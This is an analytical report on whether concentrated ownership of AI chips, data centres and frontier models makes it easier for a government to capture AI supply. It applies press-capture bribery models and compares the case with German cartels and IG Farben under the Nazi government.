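# Does concentrated AI compute or model supply make authoritarian capture easier?

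## What is claimed, and how concentrated AI supply is today

Developers train and run their models on AI compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. A finished model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run it. Most developers of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available at the time) keep the weights to themselves and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough compute can then run and alter these open-weight models. Model supply is the set of organisations able to provide models of a given capability. Concentration is the degree to which a few owners hold most of a supply.

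Authoritarian capture means a government gaining effective control of AI supply in order to escape elections, courts or other limits on its power. The claim is that this is easier when a few organisations own most AI compute or provide most of the strongest models than when supply is spread among many owners. Most writing on concentration in AI is instead about prices, competition and the political weight of large companies. A government can gain control by expropriating firms or by co-opting them, which means winning their service through payment, privilege or threat while they stay in private hands. The economist Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, describes something close to co-optation in China, where licences, credit and contracts go to politically reliable conglomerates and firms need to show loyalty to survive.

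The claim breaks into four steps:

1. A few owners hold most of the supply.
2. A government can reach those owners, through law, money or force.
3. Control of the supply helps the government to escape limits on its power.
4. With more owners, the same government would have found this harder.

The argument depends on its last step, that a larger number of owners would hold out better, and writers tend to leave this implicit. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* comes close to it. The paper lists the seizure of AI systems by "policy, force or coercion" among the ways one actor could gain a sudden advantage, and separately describes how few companies and countries hold the chips and data centres. It does not argue that more owners would have held out better. The first three steps could be true and the last one false, since a statute that binds every data centre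 in the country would bind forty owners as readily as four.

### What the claim leaves out

Governments routinely buy AI lawfully. A tax office that rents a model under a contract that auditors, courts and a legislature can examine is not an example of capture. Capture involves using control of AI to get around such checks, though the two can be hard to separate in practice because the same contract can support ordinary administration and help a government avoid oversight. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, and they find the practices in democracies too. So capture can begin under a government that still faces real elections.

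In regulatory capture, by contrast, a company gets the government to serve its interests. Frey's example is American incumbents lobbying for patent extensions and licensing hurdles. The law-review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* places the danger to democracy mainly in this kind of capture, through the influence that a few companies could gain over information and politics. A concentrated market may well produce both problems, but the two conflict to some extent, because a company strong enough to influence a government may also be strong enough to refuse its demands.

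A company's own leaders could also use its AI to take power. Stead and Hobbs treat this alongside the case of a head of state, which makes sense for their purposes because in both cases loyal AI systems replace the officials, officers or board members whose consent the leader used to need. This report has to separate the two cases because a remedy that strengthens companies against the state could make it easier for company leaders to seize power.

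The claim is mostly about the consolidation of power, in which a leader already in office removes the remaining checks, rather than the rise to office. A party out of office has no police, tax inspectors or procurement budget. It can buy AI services like anyone else, or find a sympathetic owner, but it cannot threaten owners or expropriate them. Evidence that rich owners helped a movement into office would therefore not show that concentrated ownership made them easier to control afterwards.

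### What a captured supply could be used for

Surveillance is the best-documented use of AI here. Sania and colleagues examined six AI systems, one each from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian one is Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition system. They note that this kind of surveillance existed before AI, but that AI greatly reduces the money and labour it requires. For propaganda and censorship, they point to AI-driven disinformation campaigns and to moderation algorithms that suppress posts at scale.

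Administrative uses of AI are less obvious and perhaps more important. A tax authority ordered to go after everyone who has given money to the opposition needs many auditors, some of whom will refuse or talk to a newspaper. A model that reads the files could reduce the number of auditors needed to a handful. Sania and colleagues found that the use of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment was among the features that made authoritarian practices possible. The issue is starker with weapons, because an armed drone that selects its own targets does not need a crew willing to fire on a crowd. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always depended on military and intelligence chiefs who could turn on them, and that AI could weaken this dependence.

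A government could also use control of supply to deny AI tools to its opponents, for instance by ordering cloud companies to close the accounts of an opposition newspaper. Internet shutdowns and bans on social media platforms are the closest existing practices.

Denial works only if every supplier complies. If four companies cut a newspaper off and a fifth does not, the newspaper can move to the fifth. For surveillance, administration and weapons, a government needs only one compliant company with a good enough model. Propaganda falls under both patterns, since one supplier can write the government's material but the government must reach all of them to stop anyone else's. The quality of model needed also varies by use. Face recognition does not require a frontier model, so the number of frontier developers has little bearing on whether a government can get it.

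### The layers of supply

How concentrated AI supply is depends on which part of it one measures. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A market with one firm scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

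Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, applies the index to most of the layers in the preprint *Artificial Intelligence*. The rows for chip design and data-centre ownership come from applying the same formula to the shipment and ownership estimates discussed after the table.

| Layer | Index | Equal-sized firms | Where the leading firms sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 | Netherlands |
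| Advanced packaging of AI chips | 8,100 | 1.2 | Taiwan |
| Chip design | about 4,800 | 2.1 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud rental | 1,410 | 7.1 | United States |
| Data-centre ownership | about 1,300 | 8 | United States |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 | United States, China |

**Chip design.** Nvidia and Google design the chips that provide more than four fifths of new AI computing power. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, shows Nvidia with 65.5% of the computing power shipped by five designers and Google with about 22%. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei are far behind. Nvidia's lead is larger by sales value, with Stead and Hobbs putting its share of the market at 83% in the first quarter of 2026.

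**Chip manufacture.** A single firm often has more than a four-fifths share. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, and that three firms make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the circuits. Further up the supply chain, China produces almost all the world's gallium.

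Chip manufacturing has the most extreme concentration figures in the industry, but controlling it would give a government less power than they suggest. Chips last for several years, and data centres keep working whatever happens to the factory that supplied them, so the government would control only the growth of compute. That is still substantial power, because compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, the share held by an owner cut off from new chips would fall by two thirds in a year.

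**Data-centre ownership.** The fullest public estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), reporting the same research, puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own over half of the roughly 20 million sold. Epoch AI calculates that all five companies own 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Reaching 80% would take at least two more owners, and probably three or four, because the remaining owners are each smaller than Oracle.

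Stead and Hobbs state that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI, which publishes its data and method, puts their share at about 55%. Epoch's figures are still estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and its *AI Chip Owners* warns that some of the capacity it credits to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors.

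Competition authorities use this index to judge whether firms can raise prices, and a value of about 1,300, roughly what eight equal-sized firms would produce, would not worry them much. But a government would still have few firms to deal with, especially when the five largest all have their headquarters in one country.

**Compute by country.** Estimates of each country's share differ because they measure different things. By ownership, Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. By location, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters put the United States at about three quarters and China at 15%. The Chinese figures are the least certain. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled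 chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds. These uncertainties don't change the ranking of the United States above China. Which measure matters depends on the method of capture. Location matters for seizure by soldiers, who can only occupy buildings on their own territory, while ownership matters for a court order or a threat to a contract, which works on the company wherever its machines are.

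**Cloud rental.** Owners of data centres rent much of their capacity to others. Akimitsu finds that three firms hold 63% of the cloud market, so at most three firms account for half of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud companies overall, and Epoch AI judges that they are almost certainly the largest for AI. Meta owns a great deal of compute but has no cloud division, so it hardly counts in the rental market.

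**Frontier models.** Akimitsu finds use spread over a dozen providers, which makes this the least concentrated layer in the table. But that measures customers' use, and a government seeking a particular capability cares how many organisations can provide it, which may be far fewer than twelve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute five developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, from about 1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind, and the count so far covers only American developers. Two of the five use just over half of the group's compute, and four use more than four fifths. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, by the estimate in Epoch AI's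 newsletter, so a good deal of capacity lies outside the companies that make the best-known models. These figures don't measure how far the open-weight models run on that capacity lag behind.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ordering using a quite different method. It extracted the reported ties among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and found those ties most concentrated in compute and hardware, followed by models. It counted relationships, not capacity, and its search began from 36 model providers, so it best covers the organisations around large developers.

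Those ties also mean that owners in different layers cannot be counted as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and has a newer contract for one of SpaceXAI's data centres. A government that failed to get what it wanted from Anthropic could try Amazon and Google instead.

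## How the number of suppliers changes the cost of control

The standard model of how the number of suppliers affects a government's costs is about the press. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) ask when an elected leader in a country without formal censorship can pay news outlets to suppress a damaging story. The payment can be cash, as it was for television channels in Fujimori's Peru, or a favour, such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses.

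The model has n outlets. All of them learn the same provable fact, that the leader is incompetent or dishonest, and each can print it or drop it. Readers want the story and split equally among the m outlets that carry it, so each of these earns a/m, where a is the revenue from the whole audience. An outlet that drops the story earns nothing from readers. Before publication, the leader makes each outlet a private offer for its silence. If even one outlet prints the story, all voters learn the fact and remove the leader.

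However many outlets there are, the leader has to pay each one a, the value of the whole audience, rather than a/n, the value of its share. The leader pays only when every outlet is going to accept, because one published story would waste all the other bribes. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore infer that the others are about to go quiet, and that it would have the whole audience to itself if it refused.

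Transferring a benefit is usually wasteful or risky, so the leader spends τ (tau) dollars for each dollar that reaches an outlet. Each outlet therefore costs the leader τa, and all n outlets cost nτa. The leader pays if this total is less than r, the value of staying in office. This means the leader captures the press if n < r/(τa), and otherwise the press stays free.

Suppose the whole audience is worth $100 million and transfers are costless, so that τ = 1.

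| Outlets | Each outlet's revenue if all publish | Price of each outlet's silence | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $33 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

A leader who values office at $450 million would buy every outlet if there were one or three, but would give up if there were five. If the law doubled the cost of transfers (τ = 2), the leader could afford only two outlets.

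Besley and Prat compare the model's predictions with data from 88 countries. They call a country's newspaper market concentrated if the top five titles have more than 75% of it. (AI compute would fall just short, since five companies own 71% of it.) In countries with concentrated markets, chief executives had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't claim that it shows causation. I would add that the measure ignores who the owners are, so a country whose government owns the main newspapers can count as concentrated. A leader who has been in power for decades has also had time to transfer newspapers to friendly owners, which would produce the same correlation.

 

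In the model, the number of bribes depends on the number of independent decisions, so a leader can control ten newspapers with one proprietor through a single bribe. In *On Commercial Media Bias*, Germano (2009) similarly finds that adding owners reduces commercially motivated bias more than adding outlets does. Quality also matters, because when Besley and Prat let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, only the better-staffed ones find the difficult stories, and the leader pays only those. For AI, n should therefore be the number of separate owners who can supply the capability in question.

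Capture can even increase the number of outlets. Suppose a story worth $100 million has an even chance of emerging, so outlets can expect to earn $50 million between them, and founding an outlet costs $10 million. Readers will support five outlets, one more than the leader can afford to bribe, and the press stays free. If founding an outlet costs $20 million, readers will support only two. The leader can afford to bribe both, and two more outlets then open to collect bribes. This fits the observation in *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) that captured media systems often keep dozens or even hundreds of outlets.

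### From newspapers to AI companies

A newspaper with an exclusive story can sell it to everybody because an extra copy costs very little. An AI company needs chips to serve each customer, and it may not have enough for everyone who arrives when its competitors drop out. A shortage would limit what the company could earn by refusing to comply, so a government could pay it less to comply.

Suppose ten equal AI companies share a market worth $100 million. If each could serve everyone, the government would have to pay each one $100 million, or $1 billion in total, as with the newspapers. If each has only enough compute to double its present business, a company that holds out alone can earn $20 million, so the government can buy all ten for $200 million. If all ten are running at full capacity, holding out brings in no new business, so each company costs $10 million and the total is $100 million,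 the same as for a monopolist. When compute is scarce enough, the number of companies no longer affects the total.

The price might not fall this far. The remaining company could charge more because its customers would have nowhere else to go. It could also rent extra compute, if cloud companies were still willing to deal with it, and buy more chips over a year or two. Social media has already loosened a similar capacity limit for small news outlets. *Social Media and Press Freedom* (2022) argues that it let them reach much larger audiences at a fraction of the cost, and that this raises the price of capturing the media.

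The model also assumes that the whole audience wants the suppressed product. If a government asks cloud companies to close one opposition newspaper's account, a company that refuses gains only that newspaper's business, which may be worth very little. Its main reasons to refuse are probably the trust of its other customers, who may wonder whether they are next, and the goodwill of its staff. Although limited compute makes each company cheaper to buy, the government still has to buy all of them, because the newspaper needs so little compute that a single small supplier could keep it running.

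That changes if the government can let some voters learn the news. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli 2020) alters the press model so that only some voters look for political news, while the rest choose an outlet for its sport or gossip. The government needs to keep only half the voters uninformed, so with enough outlets it can leave a few unbribed. Those outlets compete for the politically interested readers, so a bribed outlet would gain less by breaking its silence and will accept a smaller bribe.

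In their main example, 40% of voters look for political news and an outlet's profit rises with the square of its readership. The leader values office at 1. Buying enough silence costs 0.96 with three outlets, 1.12 with four and 1.28 with five. With six, the leader can leave one free, and the cost drops to 0.4. Capture is therefore possible with up to three outlets or with six or more, but not with four or five.

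The drop is this steep partly because Trombetta and Rossignoli assume that profits grow faster than readership. Without that assumption, the cost of capture would not fall towards zero as outlets multiply. An AI company short of chips is closer to the opposite case, since extra customers bring in no more money once its data centres are full. Trombetta and Rossignoli's more general point, that competition can leave firms too poor to turn down government money, applies more easily to AI companies. They cite Cagé's estimate that a new competitor cut existing French local newspapers' revenue by about 40%.

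The evidence on the press does not settle which effect is stronger. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite a study of Italian towns by Drago and colleagues, in which new local newspapers made incumbents more likely to win re-election, contrary to the simplest version of Besley and Prat's model. However, in an extension of the model, Besley and Prat show that closer scrutiny can also make politicians behave better, which gives voters less reason to remove them. The Italian result is compatible with either explanation.

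### Needing every supplier and needing one

The cases so far are ones where the government needs every supplier, or nearly every one, as it does when it wants to deny others a capability. When it wants a capability for itself and needs only one supplier, having more suppliers helps it.

Suppose each of n suppliers refuses a government's demand with probability q, independently of the others. A government that needs every supplier succeeds only if none refuses, which has probability (1−q)^n. A government that needs only one supplier fails only if all refuse, so it succeeds with probability 1−q^n. With q = 0.5 and five suppliers, the chance of success would be about 3% for a government that needs all five and about 97% for one that needs any one of them.

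| Suppliers | Success if the government needs every supplier | Success if it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Most of the change comes from the first few suppliers. Adding a second supplier changes each probability by 25 percentage points, while adding a tenth changes it by about 0.1 points.

A government consolidating its power may well want to obtain AI for itself and deny it to everyone else. With a single supplier, it is equally likely to achieve both or neither. With ten, it almost always obtains AI but almost never manages to deny it to others. Spreading supply therefore makes a complete monopoly over AI much less likely, but nearly guarantees that the government can obtain AI for surveillance or administration.

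Even suppliers that are likely to refuse a government offer limited protection when there are many of them. If ten companies decide independently and each is 90% likely to refuse, the government still has a 65% chance of finding one that agrees. When Anthropic refused the US Department of Defense's terms in 2026, the department wanted the capability for its own use, so other developers' answers mattered as much as Anthropic's.

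Like these probabilities, the price of getting one company's help falls as the number of companies grows. Suppose each company has a minimum price for helping, based on the staff and customers it expects to lose, and that this price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. A government that knows the prices chooses the cheapest company. On average, it pays $50 million if there is one company, $25 million if there are three and about $9 million if there are ten. In the press model, the total cost instead rose from $100 million to $1 billion over the same range.

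Sometimes a government needs to control most suppliers but not all. Closing four of five large cloud companies to the opposition might be enough to cripple it. Research on bribing committees suggests that buying a majority can be surprisingly cheap. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives the example of a three-member committee that decides by majority. Each member privately dislikes the proposal by some amount between 0 and 1. A briber who wants to be certain of winning with only two votes has to pay each of those members 1, for a total of 2. If the briber makes offers to all three, slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89. Each member expects that the proposal will probably pass whatever he does, so he may as well take the money.

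*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an even cheaper method. The briber promises each committee member a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that member's vote is decisive. Everyone votes yes, so no single vote is decisive and the briber pays almost nothing. This works for committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. It fails under unanimity because every vote is then decisive, just as every supplier is decisive when a government needs all of them.

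An AI executive who says that a competitor will take the contract anyway is reasoning like these committee members. But Dal Bó also shows that capture stops being free when members face a personal penalty for their own vote, whatever the outcome, or when they can make binding agreements with each other. Publishing contracts could create a similar penalty for AI companies, because customers and staff could blame each company for what it agreed to do.

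Informal talks between suppliers might also help them resist government control, though less reliably. *Naked Exclusion*, a laboratory experiment, tested a similar situation in which a seller tries to sign up enough buyers to keep a competitor out of the market. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, letting the buyers talk weakened the seller's position and won them better offers. When the seller could offer buyers different terms, it used a divide-and-conquer strategy more often if they could talk. A government can usually treat companies differently, for example by awarding a contract to one and opening a tax investigation into another.

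### When suppliers face the same pressure

The formulas above assume that each company decides independently. In practice, companies' decisions will tend to match because they face the same laws and courts, and often the same threats, and because several AI developers rent computing power from the same cloud companies.

A simple way to model shared influences on the companies is to assume a 40% chance that a common event makes them all comply or all refuse, with either outcome equally likely. Otherwise, they decide independently as before. Each company still refuses half the time. With ten companies, a government that needs all of them succeeds 20% of the time instead of 0.1%, and a government that needs only one succeeds 80% of the time instead of 99.9%. If the common event always occurs, both figures are 50%, and ten companies offer the same protection as one.

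Having many suppliers therefore gives less protection against denial when their decisions are correlated, but it is also less likely that one of them will sell the government a capability that the others refuse to sell. The effect also depends on why their decisions are correlated. A statute that compels every company to comply helps the government with both denial and obtaining capabilities, while a court ruling that strikes it down protects all the companies at once. Publicly punishing one company could frighten the others into complying, or it could convince them that they will be next and should resist together.

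Threats also reduce what a government has to pay, but the press model includes only payments. If it would take $100 million to buy an outlet's silence, a government that can impose a $60 million loss on the outlet has to pay only $40 million. If it can impose a loss of more than $100 million, it doesn't have to pay anything. A government can also threaten every company with a single law, whereas it has to bribe each one separately.

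### Whether large companies resist better

The number of suppliers doesn't show how large they are, and a common argument for concentration is that only large companies are strong enough to stand up to a government. John Kenneth Galbraith named the general idea "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that economic power on one side of a market tends to produce opposing power on the other, as when large retail chains bargain with large manufacturers, or unions with large employers. Galbraith mainly wrote about how private organisations restrain each other, so applying the idea to large companies resisting the state goes beyond his argument.

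Size probably helps a company resist government control most in litigation. Suppose a government order would cost the AI industry $100 million, and a court challenge would cost $20 million and have an even chance of succeeding. A monopolist would expect to save $50 million before legal costs, so it would sue. If there were ten equal companies, a successful challenge would protect all of them, but each could expect a lawsuit to save it only $5 million, so none would sue alone. They could share the cost through a trade association, but each would prefer the others to pay.

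Large companies may also be hard to replace. A government that depends on one supplier for its payroll, email and military logistics has to consider what happens if that supplier stops cooperating. A company with hundreds of millions of users can also tell far more people about a dispute than a small one can. In Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, buying many small media outlets is cheaper than buying a few large ones that reach the same share of voters, which gives some support to the argument that large companies are harder to control.

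But large companies also have more to lose, including mergers that need approval, government contracts, and other businesses that a regulator can help or harm. Besley and Prat represent this with τ, the cost of passing a benefit to an owner. They expect owners with diverse interests to be easier to influence because the government has more ways to reward them. Their example is Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers until 2003 and could gain from limits on Asian car imports or from spending on roads. They expect outlets with many shareholders to be the hardest to influence, and foreign owners to be more independent too.

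Amazon, Google and Microsoft have many shareholders and diverse businesses, so these predictions conflict in their case. A specialised AI developer has fewer other businesses to threaten, but it may depend heavily on a few investors and on rented compute. A government would also gain more from controlling a large AI supplier than a small one. Kennedy and Prat (2019) similarly observe that a news organisation with a large audience is better placed to sway voters.

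Whether the size or the number of suppliers matters more depends on whether the government needs all of them or only one. Suppose it needs all of them, and there are ten small companies so easily intimidated that each independently refuses only 10% of the time. There is still a 65% chance that at least one refuses, so a single large company would give better protection only if it refused more than 65% of the time. If the government needs only one supplier, then even if each of the ten small companies refuses 90% of the time, all ten refuse in only 35% of cases, and a monopolist that refuses more often than that gives better protection. But a government may respond to a refusal by replacing the company's management or expropriating the company, and with a monopolist it has to do this only once.

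## German cartels and IG Farben under the Nazi government

When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, firms in most large German industries already jointly fixed prices and output, and some had merged into monopolies or near-monopolies. American officials who governed part of Germany after the war blamed this structure for the dictatorship, and writers on monopoly have cited the case ever since.

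People often conflate two claims about big business and Hitler. Most historians now reject the first, that big business put him in office. The second is that a concentrated economy helped him remove the remaining checks on his power once he was there. This claim has better evidence, and it is the one relevant to authoritarian capture.

### From competition to cartels

A cartel is an agreement among separate firms to fix prices, output or markets. In *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, the law professor Crane (2023) follows the economist Wilhelm Röpke in dating Germany's turn towards cartels to 1879, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck began to move away from free trade. German courts enforced cartel agreements. In 1888 Bavaria's supreme court declared that prudent businessmen in a depressed industry should regulate it together. In 1897 Germany's highest court accepted that an industry might need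 a cartel to escape ruinous competition. The US Supreme Court rejected the same argument from American railways that year.

During the First World War the government compelled firms to follow price agreements and production quotas. A 1923 decree explicitly recognized cartels in law and gave the government powers to supervise them, but officials hardly used those powers.

Crane reports that one historian counted 4 cartel agreements in 1865, 300 in 1900, 1,000 in 1922 and 2,100 in 1930. The growth is clearer than any single figure, because other counts differ a good deal. For 1925, one scholar gives 3,000 cartels and another gives more than 1,500 in industry.

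In some industries cartels were a step towards merger. *Fascism and Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides by Crane (2020), describes how this happened in the chemical industry. The leading companies competed until 1904, when they formed two cartels, one of three firms and one of six. In 1925 they merged into IG Farben. During the 1930s IG Farben made all of Germany's synthetic rubber and lubricating oils, 90% of its plastics, 75% of its nitrogen and 64% of its explosives. A 64% share alone gives a market a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of at least 4,096, which is about as concentrated as high-bandwidth memory is today. These shares are for the 1930s, not the eve of Hitler's appointment, so some of IG Farben's dominance may have come from its growth under the Nazis.

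The German state had encouraged this concentration for half a century, so the case also has a reverse causation problem, which a later section covers.

### Who paid for the Nazi party before 1933

A few industrialists did support Hitler early. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate, gave money in 1923 and arranged for him to address the Industry Club in Düsseldorf in January 1932. Thyssen later wrote that large contributions from heavy industry followed this speech. But Otto Dietrich, the Nazi press chief, wrote in his 1955 memoirs that the party asked for donations at the ballroom door and got insignificant sums. *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) quotes Dietrich's account by way of the historian Volker Ullrich.

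Most other evidence supports Dietrich. The historian Henry Turner, whose *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) is the standard work, found that most of big business's political money went to the Nazis' conservative opponents. In the 1932 presidential election, most business leaders backed Paul von Hindenburg against Hitler. Prominent industrialists, including Krupp, the head of the armaments firm, donated several million marks to Hindenburg's campaign. Police in the Ruhr, the centre of heavy industry, looked for large business donations to the Nazis in 1931 and found no evidence of them. The party's money came mostly from membership dues, newspaper subscriptions and entrance fees. American investigators later reported that the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf had raised money for the party through a levy on every ton of coal, but Turner dismissed the levy as a myth.

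Businessmen also supported the Nazi party in ways other than funding it. After the party lost votes in November 1932, a group of them signed a petition urging Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. Others joined or paid for circles that advised the party on economic policy. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth traced these people through company boards and found that one in seven firms listed in Berlin had a substantive link with the party. That is many more than earlier research had suggested, although the count includes firms whose only link dates from after Hitler's appointment. A firm could also qualify through one member of its supervisory board without giving the party anything, so the result does not overturn Turner's finding about party funding.

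Turner found more support for Hitler among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the labour unions. Concentration may therefore have helped the Nazis into office by creating resentment among smaller firms, as the historian George Hallgarten had argued in 1952. If so, the cartels contributed to Hitler's rise even though the Nazis controlled none of them.

### The meeting of 20 February 1933

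Relations between business and the Nazi party changed within three weeks of Hitler's appointment. On 20 February, Hermann Göring invited leading industrialists to his residence in Berlin. Ullrich counts 27 of them, including Krupp, a board member of IG Farben and the head of United Steelworks. Hitler spoke for an hour and a half, promising to protect private property and defeat the Communists. After he left, Göring told the guests that the party had no money, and that the election due on 5 March would be the last for a long time. Hjalmar Schacht, a former president of the central bank, then asked them for three million Reichsmarks, three quarters for the Nazis and a quarter for their nationalist allies.

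Sources disagree about how much the industrialists paid. Crane writes that Schacht collected three million in donations, and Ferguson and Voth also describe a fund of three million. Stapp says the organisers asked for three million but secured only two million before the election, and spent two thirds of that. Both figures could be right if the industrialists pledged more than they had paid by polling day. IG Farben deposited 400,000 Reichsmarks on 27 February. A month later Krupp, who had opposed Hitler's candidacy the year before, led a collection that raised millions more from twenty other large firms.

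The historian Thomas Childers considers the February donation closer to political extortion than enthusiastic support, but concludes that it helped consolidate Hitler's rule. Crane describes a warmer reception. Either way, the Nazis used both threats and promises to co-opt the donors.

Having few donors to approach clearly made the collection quicker. If 27 men had split three million Reichsmarks equally, each would have paid about 111,000. To raise the same sum from 2,700 smaller firms, Schacht would have needed about 1,100 from each, with thirteen days left before the election. But the party could also raise money from large numbers of people. According to Childers, it once collected 11 million Reichsmarks from members to celebrate Hitler's birthday.

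The money's effect on the election is harder to judge. The Nazis won 44% of the vote on 5 March and, with their allies, a majority. By then Göring controlled the police in Prussia, the largest German state. The government had also used the fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, as a pretext to suspend civil liberties and attack the Communist party. If Stapp is right that a third of the fund was left over, more donations would probably not have changed the result.

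### What investors thought a connection was worth

Ferguson and Voth used share prices to measure what firms stood to gain from links with the Nazi government. If investors thought these links were valuable, shares in linked firms should have risen faster than others once Hitler took office. They collected monthly prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange from April 1932 to May 1933, and counted 115 of the firms as linked. A firm counted as linked if the firm or a member of its management or supervisory board had given the Nazi Party or its leaders money, or political support at an important moment.

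Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in linked firms rose by about 7% and other shares hardly moved. The gap was 8.4% after allowing for each firm's market value and dividends. Over the previous two months the two groups had performed almost equally well.

| Period | Political events | Extra return on linked firms |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 1932 | Nazis win 37% of the vote and discuss joining the government | 4.9% |
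| November 1932 to January 1933 | Nazis lose votes; a general becomes chancellor | No clear difference |
| January to February 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor | 1.9% |
| February to March 1933 | Reichstag fire, crackdown on Communists, new election | 4.5% |
| March to May 1933 | Parliament gives the cabinet power to make laws; government dissolves the unions | No clear difference |

The estimates for summer 1932 and for the first month after Hitler's appointment are only weakly significant. The evidence is much stronger for the jump from February to March, when investors could see that the new government was likely to last.

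Ferguson and Voth tested several other explanations. Firms on the army's lists of potential weapons suppliers seemed to do better, but allowing for this did not reduce the gain from a Nazi link. Linked firms did better in nine of the eleven sectors with enough data to compare. Some firms counted as linked only because they took part in the meeting of 20 February, after much of the period had passed. Leaving them out reduced the gap to 6.5%.

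These results show that investors expected the government to favour firms linked to it. They don't show what those firms did for the government, and they are only indirect evidence about concentration. Large firms were more likely to have links, with 38 of the 80 firms in the top fifth by market value having them, compared with 43 of the other 320. But firms in the top fifth gained no more from a link (6.6%) than the rest did (8.5%). When firms are ranked by assets, however, the 200 largest industrial companies gained about twice as much from a link as the others.

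Nazi links were also more common in some industries than in others. Among the shares that Ferguson and Voth compared by sector, 20 of 34 in steel had a link, as did 7 of 13 in electrical equipment, but only 3 of 53 in food. A few very large companies dominated steel and electrical equipment, which fits the idea that concentrated industries were easier to win over. But the government also needed these industries for rearmament, and Ferguson and Voth found that firms useful to the army were much more likely to have links. Their data can't show whether the government chose industries because they had few owners or because they made weapons.

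### Crane's five mechanisms

Hitler's position was weak when he became chancellor in January 1933. The Nazis had three of eleven cabinet posts and needed other parties' votes to pass the Enabling Act of 23 March 1933, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. President Hindenburg remained commander-in-chief until he died in August 1934, when soldiers swore their oath to Hitler. Anything that helped Hitler consolidate his power had to help during those nineteen months.

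Crane accepts that most monopolies and cartels did not support Hitler before he took office, but argues that their existence helped him afterwards, whatever their owners had wanted. He describes five ways this happened.

The most familiar account is that large firms supported Hitler in exchange for monopoly profits, which Crane calls a Faustian bargain. Hitler could threaten the firms' profits or increase them through rearmament and state patronage, and the firms could spend some of their existing profits to win his favour. The main evidence from the critical period is the donations of February and March 1933, and the firms' profits did soar later. Crane thinks the bargain would have been much harder to strike in a less concentrated economy. Small firms would have had less to offer, and the government would have had to suppress many competitors to promise them lasting monopoly profits.

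Crane is probably right about what small firms could offer, but the government could also reward a firm with contracts, without promising it a monopoly. Machinery had the most listed shares of any sector in Ferguson and Voth's comparison, and linked firms there gained about 15% more than unlinked ones. The figure is rough because only six machinery firms had links, but it suggests that investors expected favours even in an industry with dozens of firms.

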